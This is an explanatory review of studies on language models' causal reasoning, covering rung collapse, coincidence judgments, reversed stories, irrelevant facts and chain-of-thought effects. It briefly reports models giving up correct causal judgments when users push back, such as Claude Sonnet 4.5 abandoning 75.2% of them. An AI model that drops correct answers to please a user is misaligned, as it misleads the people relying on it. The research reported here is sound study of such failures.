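Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, assembled 5,147 short cases in ten fields, from medicine to sport. They sorted them by the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". In the example with X, Y and Z, the questions on the three rungs have different answers:

- **Association:** how likely is Y in cases where X is present? The answer is 68%.
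- **Intervention:** how likely is Y if somebody brings X about? The answer is 50%.
- **Counterfactual:** in a case where both occurred, would Y have occurred without X? It would, because X doesn't affect Y.

A model that answers the intervention question with the 68% makes an error that Geng and colleagues call rung collapse. They measured this on 1,360 cases in which a correlation suggests a causal claim that the model should reject. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%, though newer models have since replaced all three.

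The low error rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. Geng and colleagues reviewed the finished benchmark and found that about 6% of its cases don't properly represent the intended causal pattern, so some of GPT-5.2's 50 errors may be reasonable answers to flawed questions. Also, the correct response is always to reject the causal claim, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

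Some models did tend to reject causal claims even when they were sound, so a model can also apply "correlation is not causation" without reasoning. On a separate set of 100 cases that mixed sound and unsound claims, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the unsound ones but accepted only 40% of the sound ones. It even denied that striking a match caused it to light, arguing that oxygen and the composition of the match head were also necessary.

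### Naming an explanation and establishing it

In one CausalT5k case, a character points out that regression to the mean could undermine a claim about whether a training programme worked. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because luck contributed to the extreme results. The model has to decide whether the character's reasoning establishes that the programme was effective or ineffective.

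Suppose a company sends its lowest-scoring staff on a programme, and their average score rises from 60 to 70. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since people who had an unlucky day usually do better next time. A control group of equally low-scoring staff who stayed at work would show how much. If their average also rose to 70, the programme apparently did nothing. If it rose to 64, the programme added about 6 points. Without the control group, regression to the mean could explain none, some or all of the improvement.

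All six models that Geng and colleagues tested accepted the character's reasoning as conclusive, and one supported it with a "ceiling effect" that the case never mentioned. This is a spurious link of the causal kind, but a subtle one, because the models avoided the obvious mistake of crediting the programme with the improvement and then made the same mistake with the alternative explanation. The wording may have contributed, since the character is right to raise the problem, and a reader who took the question to be whether the criticism was sound would also say yes.

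The opposite failure is to name a confounder and then ignore it. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates, and national wealth contributes to both. Asked whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates, GPT-4o acknowledged the role of wealth but still concluded that "the evidence weakly supports a positive relationship". This is true of the correlation, but as an answer to that question it makes the correlation sound causal.

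Geng and colleagues looked for this pattern in five models' answers to 1,000 cases. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it without acting on it in the final answer. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 49.5% of cases, yet Chang and Geng report that it was 96.2% accurate on what appears to be the same set. The measure therefore probably includes answers that reach the right verdict but express too much confidence in the causal claim or don't say what evidence is missing.

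### What a causal critique recovers

In the training-programme case, three to five of the six models (50% to 83%) changed their answer after a critique of their causal reasoning. The method, epistemic regret minimization, comes from Chang and Geng. A critic checks the chain of thought for omitted confounders, open back-door paths, and correlations treated as the results of interventions, and the model then answers again. They also propose using such critiques as a reward in training, but haven't yet trained a language model this way.

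They applied the critique to answers they already knew were wrong and compared it with prompts that challenged only the outcome, such as "Are you sure?". The shares of wrong answers corrected, in per cent, were:

| Test | Model | Wrong answers | Outcome-only prompt | Non-causal critique | Causal critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | GPT-4 Turbo | 170 | 31.4 | not tested | 90.5 |
| Main test | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 24.5 | not tested | 77.6 |
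| Critiques of equal length | GPT-4 Turbo | 782 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| Critiques of equal length | GPT-5.2 | 369 | 52.6 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| Comparison with other methods | GPT-4 Turbo | 170 | 52.9 | not tested | 64.1 |

The conditions of the main test favoured the critique. Chang and Geng drew the critique's content from the benchmark's own explanation of the right answer, and they also told the model that it had been wrong, which reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

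The tests with critiques of equal length are more informative. The non-causal critique had the same structure and tone but no causal vocabulary, and it produced most of the improvement. Causal content added a statistically significant 5.9 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and had no measurable effect for GPT-5.2. So GPT-5.2 seems to have benefited from any detailed request to reconsider. The large gap in the main test also shrank to 11 points when Chang and Geng compared the critique with other methods on 170 of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers.

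A critic that read only the case and the model's reasoning did worse than one with the answer key, but it never led either model to change a correct answer in about 300 tests. It corrected 55.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, compared with 34.5% for a version without causal content. Its feedback did not state that the answer was wrong. When that statement was added, the models changed 10% to 31% of their correct answers.

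That risk matters because users don't know in advance which answers need correcting, and many models change their answers whenever a user challenges them. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75.2% of its correct causal judgments when the user pushed back.

A change of answer doesn't always show better reasoning either. All six models agreed that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s. CausalT5k marks this claim as invalid because the case leaves out what would have happened under another policy, and every model changed its answer after receiving a critique that described this flaw. Many historians would defend the original answer, so the models may simply have adopted the critic's standard.

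### Knowing when the graph gives no answer

Most of the models in these studies are from 2025 or earlier, but Leban and colleagues tested twelve more recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They gave each model a story that described a causal graph, along with a table of data and tools for analysing it. The graph could not support an answer to some of the questions, and the correct response to those was to abstain.

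In one story, farmers irrigate more when they receive a subsidy, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so the analyst can't use the adjustment formula. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it changes irrigation and affects erosion only through irrigation. An instrument alone doesn't determine the average effect across all fields, although it may seem to get around the unmeasured confounder. The analyst needs a further assumption, such as that irrigation adds the same amount of erosion everywhere.

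Every model recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error came at the next step, when they claimed, usually because of an instrument, that the graph allowed an estimate it did not support. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

The models' scores differed widely. The harder of the two exams had 97 questions that called for a definite choice or an abstention. GPT-6 Astra got 86.6% of them right in all three attempts, compared with 81.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 57.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.0% for the small open model Gemma 4 26B. Astra also used the fewest tokens, about 16,000 per task, while some lower-scoring models used more than a million.

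## Coincidence and order of events taken for causation

In the examples with confounders, the mistaken causal claim was based on a real correlation. People also infer causes where there is no correlation, just because two things often happen together, and they tend to assume that an earlier event caused a later one. Researchers have found both tendencies in language models.

The studies of patient records and of training on event order measured answers models gave without writing any steps, so these studies concern causal judgment in general. The experiments on stories and the METER benchmark compared answers with and without written steps.

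### Judging a medicine from patient records

Psychologists study inferences from coincidence with the contingency judgment task. A participant sees a series of records, usually 20 to 100, each of which says whether a patient took a medicine and whether the patient recovered. The participant then rates how effective the medicine is, typically from 0 to 100. The measure of what the records support is the recovery rate with the medicine minus the rate without it:

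Δp = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

Here a is the number of treated patients who recovered and b the number who didn't, and c and d are the same numbers for untreated patients.

Suppose 45 of 60 patients who take a medicine recover, and so do 15 of 20 who don't take it. Then Δp = 45/60 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the records give no reason to think that the medicine works. Yet more than half of the 80 patients, 45 of them, took it and recovered. Anyone who mainly notices those 45 will probably think the medicine works.

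People often mistake coincidence for causation. In one experiment, the outcome occurred in 75% of cases whether or not the supposed cause was present. Only 3% of participants gave the supposed cause a rating of zero, and 87% rated it 50 or more.

The October 2025 version of *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* set this task for three language models. The researchers generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, each with the same recovery rate for treated and untreated patients. Some of the treatments and illnesses were invented ("Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn") or unnamed ("Medicine Y" for "Disease X"). Others were real, such as acupuncture for labour pain and paracetamol for fever. Each model rated every list ten times:

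| Model (2024) | Average rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. Knowledge of real medicines can't explain the ratings, which were slightly higher for the invented and unnamed treatments.

The prompt told the models to reply with only a number, and none of them is a reasoning model, so the results don't show how chain-of-thought reasoning would handle the task. A model that wrote out its steps could count the four groups of patients and calculate both rates. Without steps, the models had to judge up to 100 records at once, and some of the error may come from poor counting. Poor counting probably doesn't explain all of it, because counting mistakes should make a medicine look harmful about as often as helpful, and GPT-4o-mini never gave a zero.

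Zero is also a strict standard, because equal recovery rates among a few dozen patients don't rule out a small effect. The scale has no negative numbers, so uncertainty can only raise the rating. But an average of 76 is still far too high on a scale where 50 means "quite effective".

The order of the records may have helped raise the ratings. In the one list that the paper prints in full, the first 13 of the 32 patients all took the medicine and recovered. The researchers note that such an order could have this effect, but they didn't vary it. They also give the recovery rate for this list as 80% in both groups. The records show a rate of 50% in both, with 13 of 26 treated patients and 3 of 6 untreated patients recovering, so there is still no difference between the groups.

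The researchers didn't give the lists to people, and they consider existing results for people unsuitable for a direct comparison because human participants normally see one record at a time, while the models received the whole list. The researchers conclude that the models reproduce causal language without understanding it. The ratings don't settle whether the models understand causation, because people make the same mistake and presumably do understand what a cause is. Models also don't always share human habits. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder report that most of more than 20 models reasoned in a more rule-like way than people when judging two causes of one effect.

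In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) asked the same three models to write catchy headlines about 100 meaningless correlations. Gemini 1.5 Pro used causal wording in 34% of its headlines and GPT-4o-mini in 35%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22% that an earlier study found in press releases written by people.

### Training on the order of events

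The 2024 version of *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* also included cases in which the supposed effect came before the cause. Timing can rule out a causal claim but can't establish one. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* tested whether models distinguish between the two when their training text gives only the timing of events.

The researchers invented 100 events, named "event1" to "event100", and a graph of which events caused which. They trained Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, on texts that stated only the order of events, such as "event1 preceded event2". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to three claims: that event1 causes event2, that event2 causes event1, and that neither causes the other. They took the most probable claim as the model's answer, so the models wrote no reasoning.

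At first, the models learned word order instead of timing. In one training set, the earlier event always came first in the sentence. The 7-billion-parameter model identified the true cause 93% of the time when the test claim also named the cause first ("event1 causes event2"), but only 2% of the time when it named the effect first ("event2 is caused by event1"). Training on sentences that named the later event first ("event2 followed event1") reversed the pattern, with scores of 0% on cause-first claims and 100% on effect-first claims. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters had the same problem. Reversing the word order in as little as a tenth of the training sentences made the models rely less on word order.

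Once the word order was random, the models learned to draw some correct causal inferences from the timing of events. In 77% of cases, the smallest model correctly inferred that a later event does not cause an earlier one, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models also committed the post hoc fallacy, concluding that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the 33% expected from guessing among three claims. Larger models did this more often than smaller ones.

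That baseline makes the fallacy look stronger than it was, because a model that correctly ruled out backward causation and then guessed between the two remaining claims would choose the forward one half the time. The earlier event also did cause the later one in every pair in this test, so the models' conclusion was true in the invented world, although their training text stated only the timing.

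The models did worse with text that does support a causal conclusion. The researchers trained a separate model on statements equivalent to "if event1 had not happened, event2 would not have happened". The 7-billion-parameter model identified the cause in 29% of cases, slightly below chance, and the larger models did no better than chance.

Further training reduced the post hoc fallacy. The researchers added explicit claims about some pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs without an explicit claim, the model chose "neither causes the other" more often than the forward claim. This may be a real correction, or the model may only have become more inclined to deny causation. The test contained no unrelated pairs, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

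*CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests whether models can tell if one statement explains another. Larger models were better at recognising valid explanations, but also more likely to accept invalid ones when the two statements shared words or concepts.

Models can also attribute a problem to an event that happened after the problem began. In their guide to classifying diagnostic errors, Riddell and colleagues give the example of a model that attributes memory problems beginning at 12:15 to a background save that started at 12:20.

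### Stories told in reverse

The Llama 2 experiment tested what models infer from their training text. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) instead put the events in the prompt, as a short story that stated every causal link. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, which newer models have since replaced.

A model generated everyday events. The researchers arranged some of them in a causal chain, and the model wrote one sentence for each link. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The forward story presents these events from cause to effect. The reverse story begins with the fundraiser, which the wine tasting made possible, and then goes back to the tasting, which the organisers held because the exhibition had drawn a sophisticated audience.

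The wording leaves little doubt about what caused what. Some of the researchers read 100 stories without seeing the original chains and recovered the correct order in 98% of them.

The models had to answer questions such as whether the exhibition directly or indirectly caused the fundraiser. GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reverse ones, especially when the story contained many events. It often treated the event mentioned first as the cause. Llama 2 had also relied on word order, but it had only timing to learn from, whereas GPT-4o contradicted causal links that the story stated explicitly.

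Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the results. Three examples with answers didn't help much either, although one of them was a reverse story.

Reverse stories can differ from forward ones in more than their order. Yamin and colleagues also built stories from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. In one of these reverse stories, bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then to rejection and finally to anger. Each of its three sentences repeats the same long clause about "a seething anger", which may make the story harder to follow regardless of order.

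*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on which of two events came first, not on which caused the other. All four models were less accurate when the text told the events in reverse order. GPT-6-Luna, for example, correctly answered about 28% of the reversed pairs and 44% of the others. For three of the models, about three-quarters of the wrong answers on reversed pairs matched the order in which the text told the events.

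This difference was not statistically significant for any model once the analysis controlled for the distance between the sentences and for which answer was correct. An analysis that controlled only for distance found an effect of the order in which events are told in three of the models, but not in GPT-6-Luna. The evidence that current models still depend on this order is therefore mixed.

### Stories that contradict general knowledge

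Yamin and colleagues also tested stories with surprising causal links. In one, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her cognitive function. The stressful job does lead to happiness in this story, but a model that relies on associations from training about stressful jobs will answer that it doesn't.

For the CauseNet stories, the researchers first asked the model whether each cause would typically have the effect in question. About 5% of the relations conflicted with the model's answers, such as one that leads from stream-bank erosion to higher prices. They then compared 100 stories that contained a conflict with 100 that didn't, all told in forward order. Each story existed in two versions, one with sentences written by GPT-4o and one with sentences taken from the web. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

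| Model and source of the sentences | Conflict with prior knowledge | Direct question | Step by step | Chain drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model-written | No | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o, model-written | Yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, web | No | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o, web | Yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | No | 88.4 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | Yes | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
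| Llama 3.1 8B, web | No | 81.6 | 79.2 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | Yes | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.9 and 5.5 percentage points when the story conflicted with the model's knowledge. These gains closed less than a fifth of the gap between stories with and without a conflict. With Llama, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

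Some of the answers marked wrong on web sentences may be reasonable readings. The researchers joined sentences from different sources, and a word can change its meaning from one sentence to the next. In the web version of the bankruptcy story, the rejection that angers someone comes from a description of a workplace-style bully, while the rejection in the next sentence is a lender turning down an application. A careful reader could deny that bankruptcy caused the bully's anger.

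### Why drawing a causal chain helped

For the last column of the table, the model receives the story and a shuffled list of all its events, and has to arrange them in a single causal chain. The researchers then read the answer to the question about two events from the chain instead of asking the model. If the exhibition comes before the fundraiser, for example, the answer is that the exhibition caused the fundraiser. With this method, GPT-4o was as accurate on reverse stories as on forward ones.

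The benefit depended on keeping the story out of the final step. When Yamin and colleagues gave a model both its own chain and the story, then asked the question again, the improvement on reverse stories disappeared. A model could therefore work out the correct order and still give an answer that contradicted it.

Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the chain forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again lets it return to the shortcut. The timing of the question may also matter, because a step-by-step prompt names the two events at the start, and the first step can already draw on the model's prior assumptions about them. When the model builds a chain, it hasn't yet been given the two events in the question, so it has to place every event in the chain.

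Part of the advantage, however, comes from instructing the model that all the events belong to one chain, so it only has to find their order. A model that answers the direct question also has to decide whether there is any effect. If a document included unrelated events, the same instructions would force the model to invent links. Yamin and colleagues also tried CauseNet stories with common causes and common effects. These lowered accuracy less than reverse order or conflicts with prior knowledge did, and having the model draw a graph first did not significantly improve accuracy.

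### True but irrelevant answers in METER

Every event in those stories was part of the causal structure, but ordinary texts also contain facts that are not. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose such facts as causes. They collected 4,145 short passages, mainly from existing news and Wikipedia datasets, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each.

One question asks for a cause or effect stated in the passage. The others ask what would follow from a new action and what would have happened if a past event had been different. These correspond to the intervention and counterfactual rungs of the ladder of causation. Li and colleagues removed causal pairs that language models could recognise without the passage, so general knowledge alone should seldom be enough to answer the questions.

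The wrong options are of four kinds. For a passage in which brake failure causes a car crash on Main Street, they might be:

- **Irrelevant fact:** the car was driving on Main Street, which is true but didn't cause the crash.
- **Unfounded statement:** the driver was looking at a phone, which the passage doesn't mention.
- **Contradictory statement:** the brakes were working normally.
- **Causal reversal:** the crash made the brakes fail.

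A model that blames Main Street makes both kinds of spurious link at once.

The models did well when the passage stated the answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 93.5% of these questions right and GPT-5 got 93.0%, compared with 95.8% for five students who answered a sample of 100. On the counterfactual questions, the two models scored 73.1% and 72.1%, while the students scored 91.0%.

Li and colleagues then sorted the errors of two models. When the passage stated the answer, irrelevant facts accounted for 46% of the errors made by Gemini 3 Flash and 55% of those made by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On counterfactual questions, the shares were 16% and 24%. The paper concludes that irrelevant facts cause errors mainly on the easier questions, and that models facing harder ones tend to stop relying on the passage.

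But these are shares of errors, and the models made far more errors on the harder questions. Multiplying each share by the model's error rate gives the percentage of all answers that were irrelevant facts:

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, step by step | Gemini 3 Flash, examples without steps | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cause or effect | 4.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Intervention | 4.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
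| Counterfactual | 4.9 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 13.7 |

Models chose irrelevant facts at least as often on the harder questions. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose slightly and Qwen3-4B's almost doubled, but both models' other errors grew faster.

Gemini 3 Flash chose irrelevant facts more often with step-by-step prompting, but the steps may not be the cause, because examples without written reasoning raised the rate almost as much. Qwen3-4B's rate on questions with a stated answer was the same with and without steps.

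To see where the errors came from, Li and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-4B's choice of option. On questions with a stated answer, the relevant sentences had less estimated influence on wrong choices than on right ones, and the rest of the passage had more. This is a correlation, like the attention measurements in NoisyBench. The researchers also repeated the relevant sentences in a separate part of the prompt, which raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on stated answers, 2.5 on interventions and 4.6 on counterfactuals. People had chosen those sentences, so the test doesn't show that a model could have found them itself.

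When the passage stated the answer, step-by-step prompting lowered overall accuracy for all nine models that Li and colleagues tested with it, by 0.7 to 5.1 percentage points. It raised accuracy for five of the nine on questions about interventions and for six on counterfactuals. Finding a stated cause takes little more than locating the right sentence, so reasoning in steps helps less there than when the model has to work out what would follow from a change.

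Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained to reason, but without the loss on easy questions. They compared two versions of Qwen3-Next, and the reasoning version was more accurate by 0.8 points when the passage stated the answer, 2.4 points on interventions and 6.1 points on counterfactuals.

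## Whether step-by-step reasoning causes the error or catches it

When o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, its written steps may have caused the mistake, because a model that writes out a solution tries to use every number. Or the model may have misread the remark about their size before it wrote anything, and the steps only carried the mistake into the answer. A third possibility is that written steps may usually help a model reject an irrelevant remark but failed to do so this time.

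These explanations predict different results when researchers switch reasoning off or alter a step:

| Explanation | With reasoning off | When a step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps create the link | The distractor does less damage | Correcting the bad step corrects the answer |
| Steps pass on an earlier mistake | The distractor does about the same damage | The answer may stay wrong, or the mistake may return in a later step |
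| Steps help reject the link | The distractor does more damage | Removing the model's checks produces more wrong answers |

Damage here means the drop in accuracy when researchers add the distractor, measured separately with and without reasoning. Suppose that with reasoning, a model scores 95% on clean problems and 85% on problems with the distractor, and that without reasoning it scores 80% and 78%. Reasoning improves accuracy on both kinds of problem, but the distractor lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points with reasoning and only 2 without. The same model can also create a causal link in one problem and reject one in another, and its average accuracy shows only the net effect.

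### Changing the instruction or the steps

Bao and colleagues tested their graph of how the instruction, reasoning steps and answer are related by changing one variable while holding another fixed. They used four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) on six arithmetic and logic tasks.

To test whether the steps affect the answer, the researchers kept the instruction and altered the steps. In arithmetic they replaced the numbers with random ones, and in logic they negated the last third of the statements. For four of the tasks they also supplied correct steps. To test whether the instruction affects the answer directly, they kept the steps and either reworded the instruction or added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

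They measured each effect as an average treatment effect. For the steps, this is

ATE = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)

where Z is the instruction, do(X) means that the researchers set the steps, and the average of Y is the model's accuracy. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on two of the tasks was, in per cent:

| Task | Model's own steps | Correct steps | Steps with random numbers | Own steps, wrong opinion in the instruction |
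|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 74.2 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 74.6 |
| Addition of long numbers | 78.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 22.8 |

On the word problems, the answer followed the steps, and the wrong opinion made no difference. On addition, the steps made no significant difference, but the opinion changed most of the answers even though the steps stayed the same. Someone's opinion has no bearing on a sum, so here irrelevant text affected the answer directly rather than through the steps. The test can't show whether the opinion would also have changed the steps, because the model didn't write new ones.

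Bao and colleagues sorted the 24 combinations of model and task by whether the instruction and the reasoning steps had statistically significant effects on the answer. In 4 combinations, only the steps did, which is the ideal pattern. In 5, only the instruction did, in 10 both did, and in 5 neither did. All four ideal cases came from the two OpenAI models, but the steps had no significant effect on GPT-4's answers in addition. Putting worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers depend more on the steps.

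Some of the missing effects may be due to small samples. On a logic task with 204 problems, the wrong opinion lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2.5 points, which counted as no effect. On another with 600 problems, a smaller drop of 1.7 points counted as an effect.

### When the steps already contain the answer

A simpler possible explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo's dependence on the steps in word problems is that it copies the answer stated at the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a model that reads a finished chain may copy the final answer and ignore the calculation before it. Solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so a researcher who corrupts the last third of the chain by changing its numbers also makes that line wrong.

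Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, 300 problems with their solutions. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. Garcia then removed only the line that stated the answer and repeated the test. This time the corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%, so nearly all the apparent importance of the last steps had come from the answer line.

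In another test, the reasoning was correct and the stated answer was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong stated answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, so larger models may be much less prone to this error.

Despite these results, the steps can still affect the answer. When the models wrote their own chains, the final answer was determined early in fewer than 5% of cases. On 60 artificial problems whose last steps didn't restate the answer, corrupting the first third of the chain lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points. Garcia's conclusion is about how a model uses a completed chain.

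Copying may explain part of the contrast that Bao and colleagues found. The last step of a word problem normally produces the answer, so a model that copied the last number would score close to 100% with correct steps and close to zero with random numbers. Long addition works digit by digit, so the steps may never show the whole sum for the model to copy.

The same problem would affect an experiment on the kiwis. Suppose a researcher corrects the subtraction but leaves "185" on the last line, and the model answers 185. The model may only have copied the number, but the result would suggest that the subtraction had no influence. A better test would cut the chain just after the corrected step and let the model write the rest. Garcia also recommends corrupting each part of the chain in turn and checking how well the model does with no chain, since a model that can answer from the question alone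 will seem unaffected by bad steps.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. They used 100 problems for each kind of change to that beginning. Inserting a wrong calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60% but that of large models much less, so it was often the large models that caught the mistake and the small ones that carried it forward.

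Unnecessary remarks between the steps reduced accuracy by only 0–6%, even in the smallest models. But the example that Aravindan and Kejriwal print is a poor test of whether irrelevant text in a chain is harmful. It asks how old Rachel is if she is four years older than Leah and their ages add up to 34. The answer is 19, which the added remarks give as both Rachel's age this year and her favourite number. The printed chain also keeps every step of the original solution, including the last, so a model could copy the answer from several places. Even in a better example, a remark that no calculation uses would not be a spurious link. The test shows that a model can ignore unused text in its chain, which is easier than undoing a subtraction.

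### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also leave the text of the steps alone and change what the model has computed from it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, ran a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each problem twice, with and without written steps. A language model represents each token internally as lists of numbers. They replaced the lists at the positions of the steps with lists from the run without steps, and measured how far the log-probability of a fixed answer fell. They then made the same replacement at random positions outside the steps, for comparison. Their score for the influence of the steps is

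influence = (Δ_steps − Δ_other) / (Δ_steps + Δ_other)

where each Δ is the fall in log-probability, and a negative result counts as zero. If replacing the steps costs 0.6 and replacing other positions costs 0.2, the influence is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Unlike the attention measurements in NoisyBench, this intervention can show causation. The score was zero for four of eight problems, including both general-knowledge questions, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often do not depend on the reasoning steps.

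The evidence is weak because the experiment used only eight problems on a tiny model, and the highest score is 0.375 in the text but 0.564 in the results table. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the steps had no effect, because if both replacements lower the log-probability by 2, the score is zero even though the answer depended on the steps. The experiment didn't trace a distractor from the prompt to the answer, which an explanation of spurious links would need to do.

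### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models let the user turn off the long chain of thought, so the same model can be compared with and without it. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two small 2025 models of this kind, Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, on 6,828 multiple-choice questions from a school science dataset that also covers language.

Gemini 2.5 Pro generated two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading statements for each question, all about the same length. For example, one question is which figure of speech appears in the remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant any more because it's too crowded. The answer is a paradox. An irrelevant statement correctly defines hyperbole, and a misleading one falsely defines a paradox as an exaggeration.

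Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows. Where one statement was added, the figures are for the first of the two of its kind:

| Added text | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, reasoning on | Hunyuan, reasoning off | Hunyuan, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| One helpful statement | 90.3 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
| One irrelevant statement | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
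| One misleading statement | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading statements | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

Misleading statements lowered scores more when reasoning was on. One statement lowered Qwen's score by 16.4 points with reasoning and 10.2 without. Qwen started from a higher score with reasoning, but its relative drop was also larger, at 17% compared with 12%. Hunyuan's relative drops were 14% with reasoning and less than 1% without. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of misinformation.

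Even so, both models were more accurate with reasoning on in every condition except when Hunyuan was given two misleading statements. Leaving reasoning on is therefore usually the better choice, although bad information reduces accuracy more when it is on.

The misleading statements are false rather than irrelevant, and this difference also matters for the hard negatives in NoisyBench. When a model accepts a misleading statement, its reasoning carries forward an error that was already in the prompt.

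The irrelevant statements are the better test of distraction, and their effects were small. Adding one lowered Qwen's score by 1.5 points with reasoning and 0.8 without. Hunyuan's score fell 0.6 points with reasoning and rose 3.2 without. The irrelevance may not have caused Qwen's loss, because the second *helpful* statement lowered its score by 1.9 points with reasoning. In the restaurant example, that statement correctly defines the wrong option. Perhaps any extra text that draws attention away from the right option lowers scores slightly.

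Zhao and colleagues also compared individual answers, but only for questions without added text. Switching reasoning on changed 10.9% of Qwen's answers from wrong to right and 1.1% from right to wrong. For Hunyuan, the figures were 20.5% and 7.5%. So reasoning sometimes introduces an error even without a distractor. The same comparison on questions with an irrelevant statement would show how often reasoning creates a mistaken link to that statement and how often it removes one.

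### Asking for steps when the evidence is weak

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judgments about whether a character in a story has good enough reason to change a belief. For example, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if the foam tastes of almonds, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because the carton could be for another drink.

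Chan and colleagues call the carton a hard negative. Unlike the hard negatives described earlier, it has some bearing on the question, but doesn't settle it. A model that accepts it has drawn an unsupported inference from relevant evidence.

In the noisy version of the test, each story also contains a distracting cue. Chan and colleagues compared a direct prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The changes, in percentage points, were:

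| Model | Weak cues rejected | Good evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Medium | +10.2 | −13.7 |
| GPT-4o | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.7 | +0.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | −1.7 | −12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3.1 | +9.1 |
| Average | +2.4 | −2.1 |

The average improvement in rejecting weak cues with step-by-step reasoning comes from two 2024 models, Phi-3-Medium and GPT-4o. The other six models average −0.1. Phi-3-Medium also became much less willing to accept good evidence, so it may only have become more cautious. DeepSeek-R1 accepted more weak cues and more good evidence. Only GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 improved at both rejecting weak cues and accepting good evidence.

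DeepSeek-R1 and several others are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned even under the direct prompt, and asking for steps may have changed little except the style of the answer. This comparison is therefore more informative for Phi-3-Medium and GPT-4o than for them.

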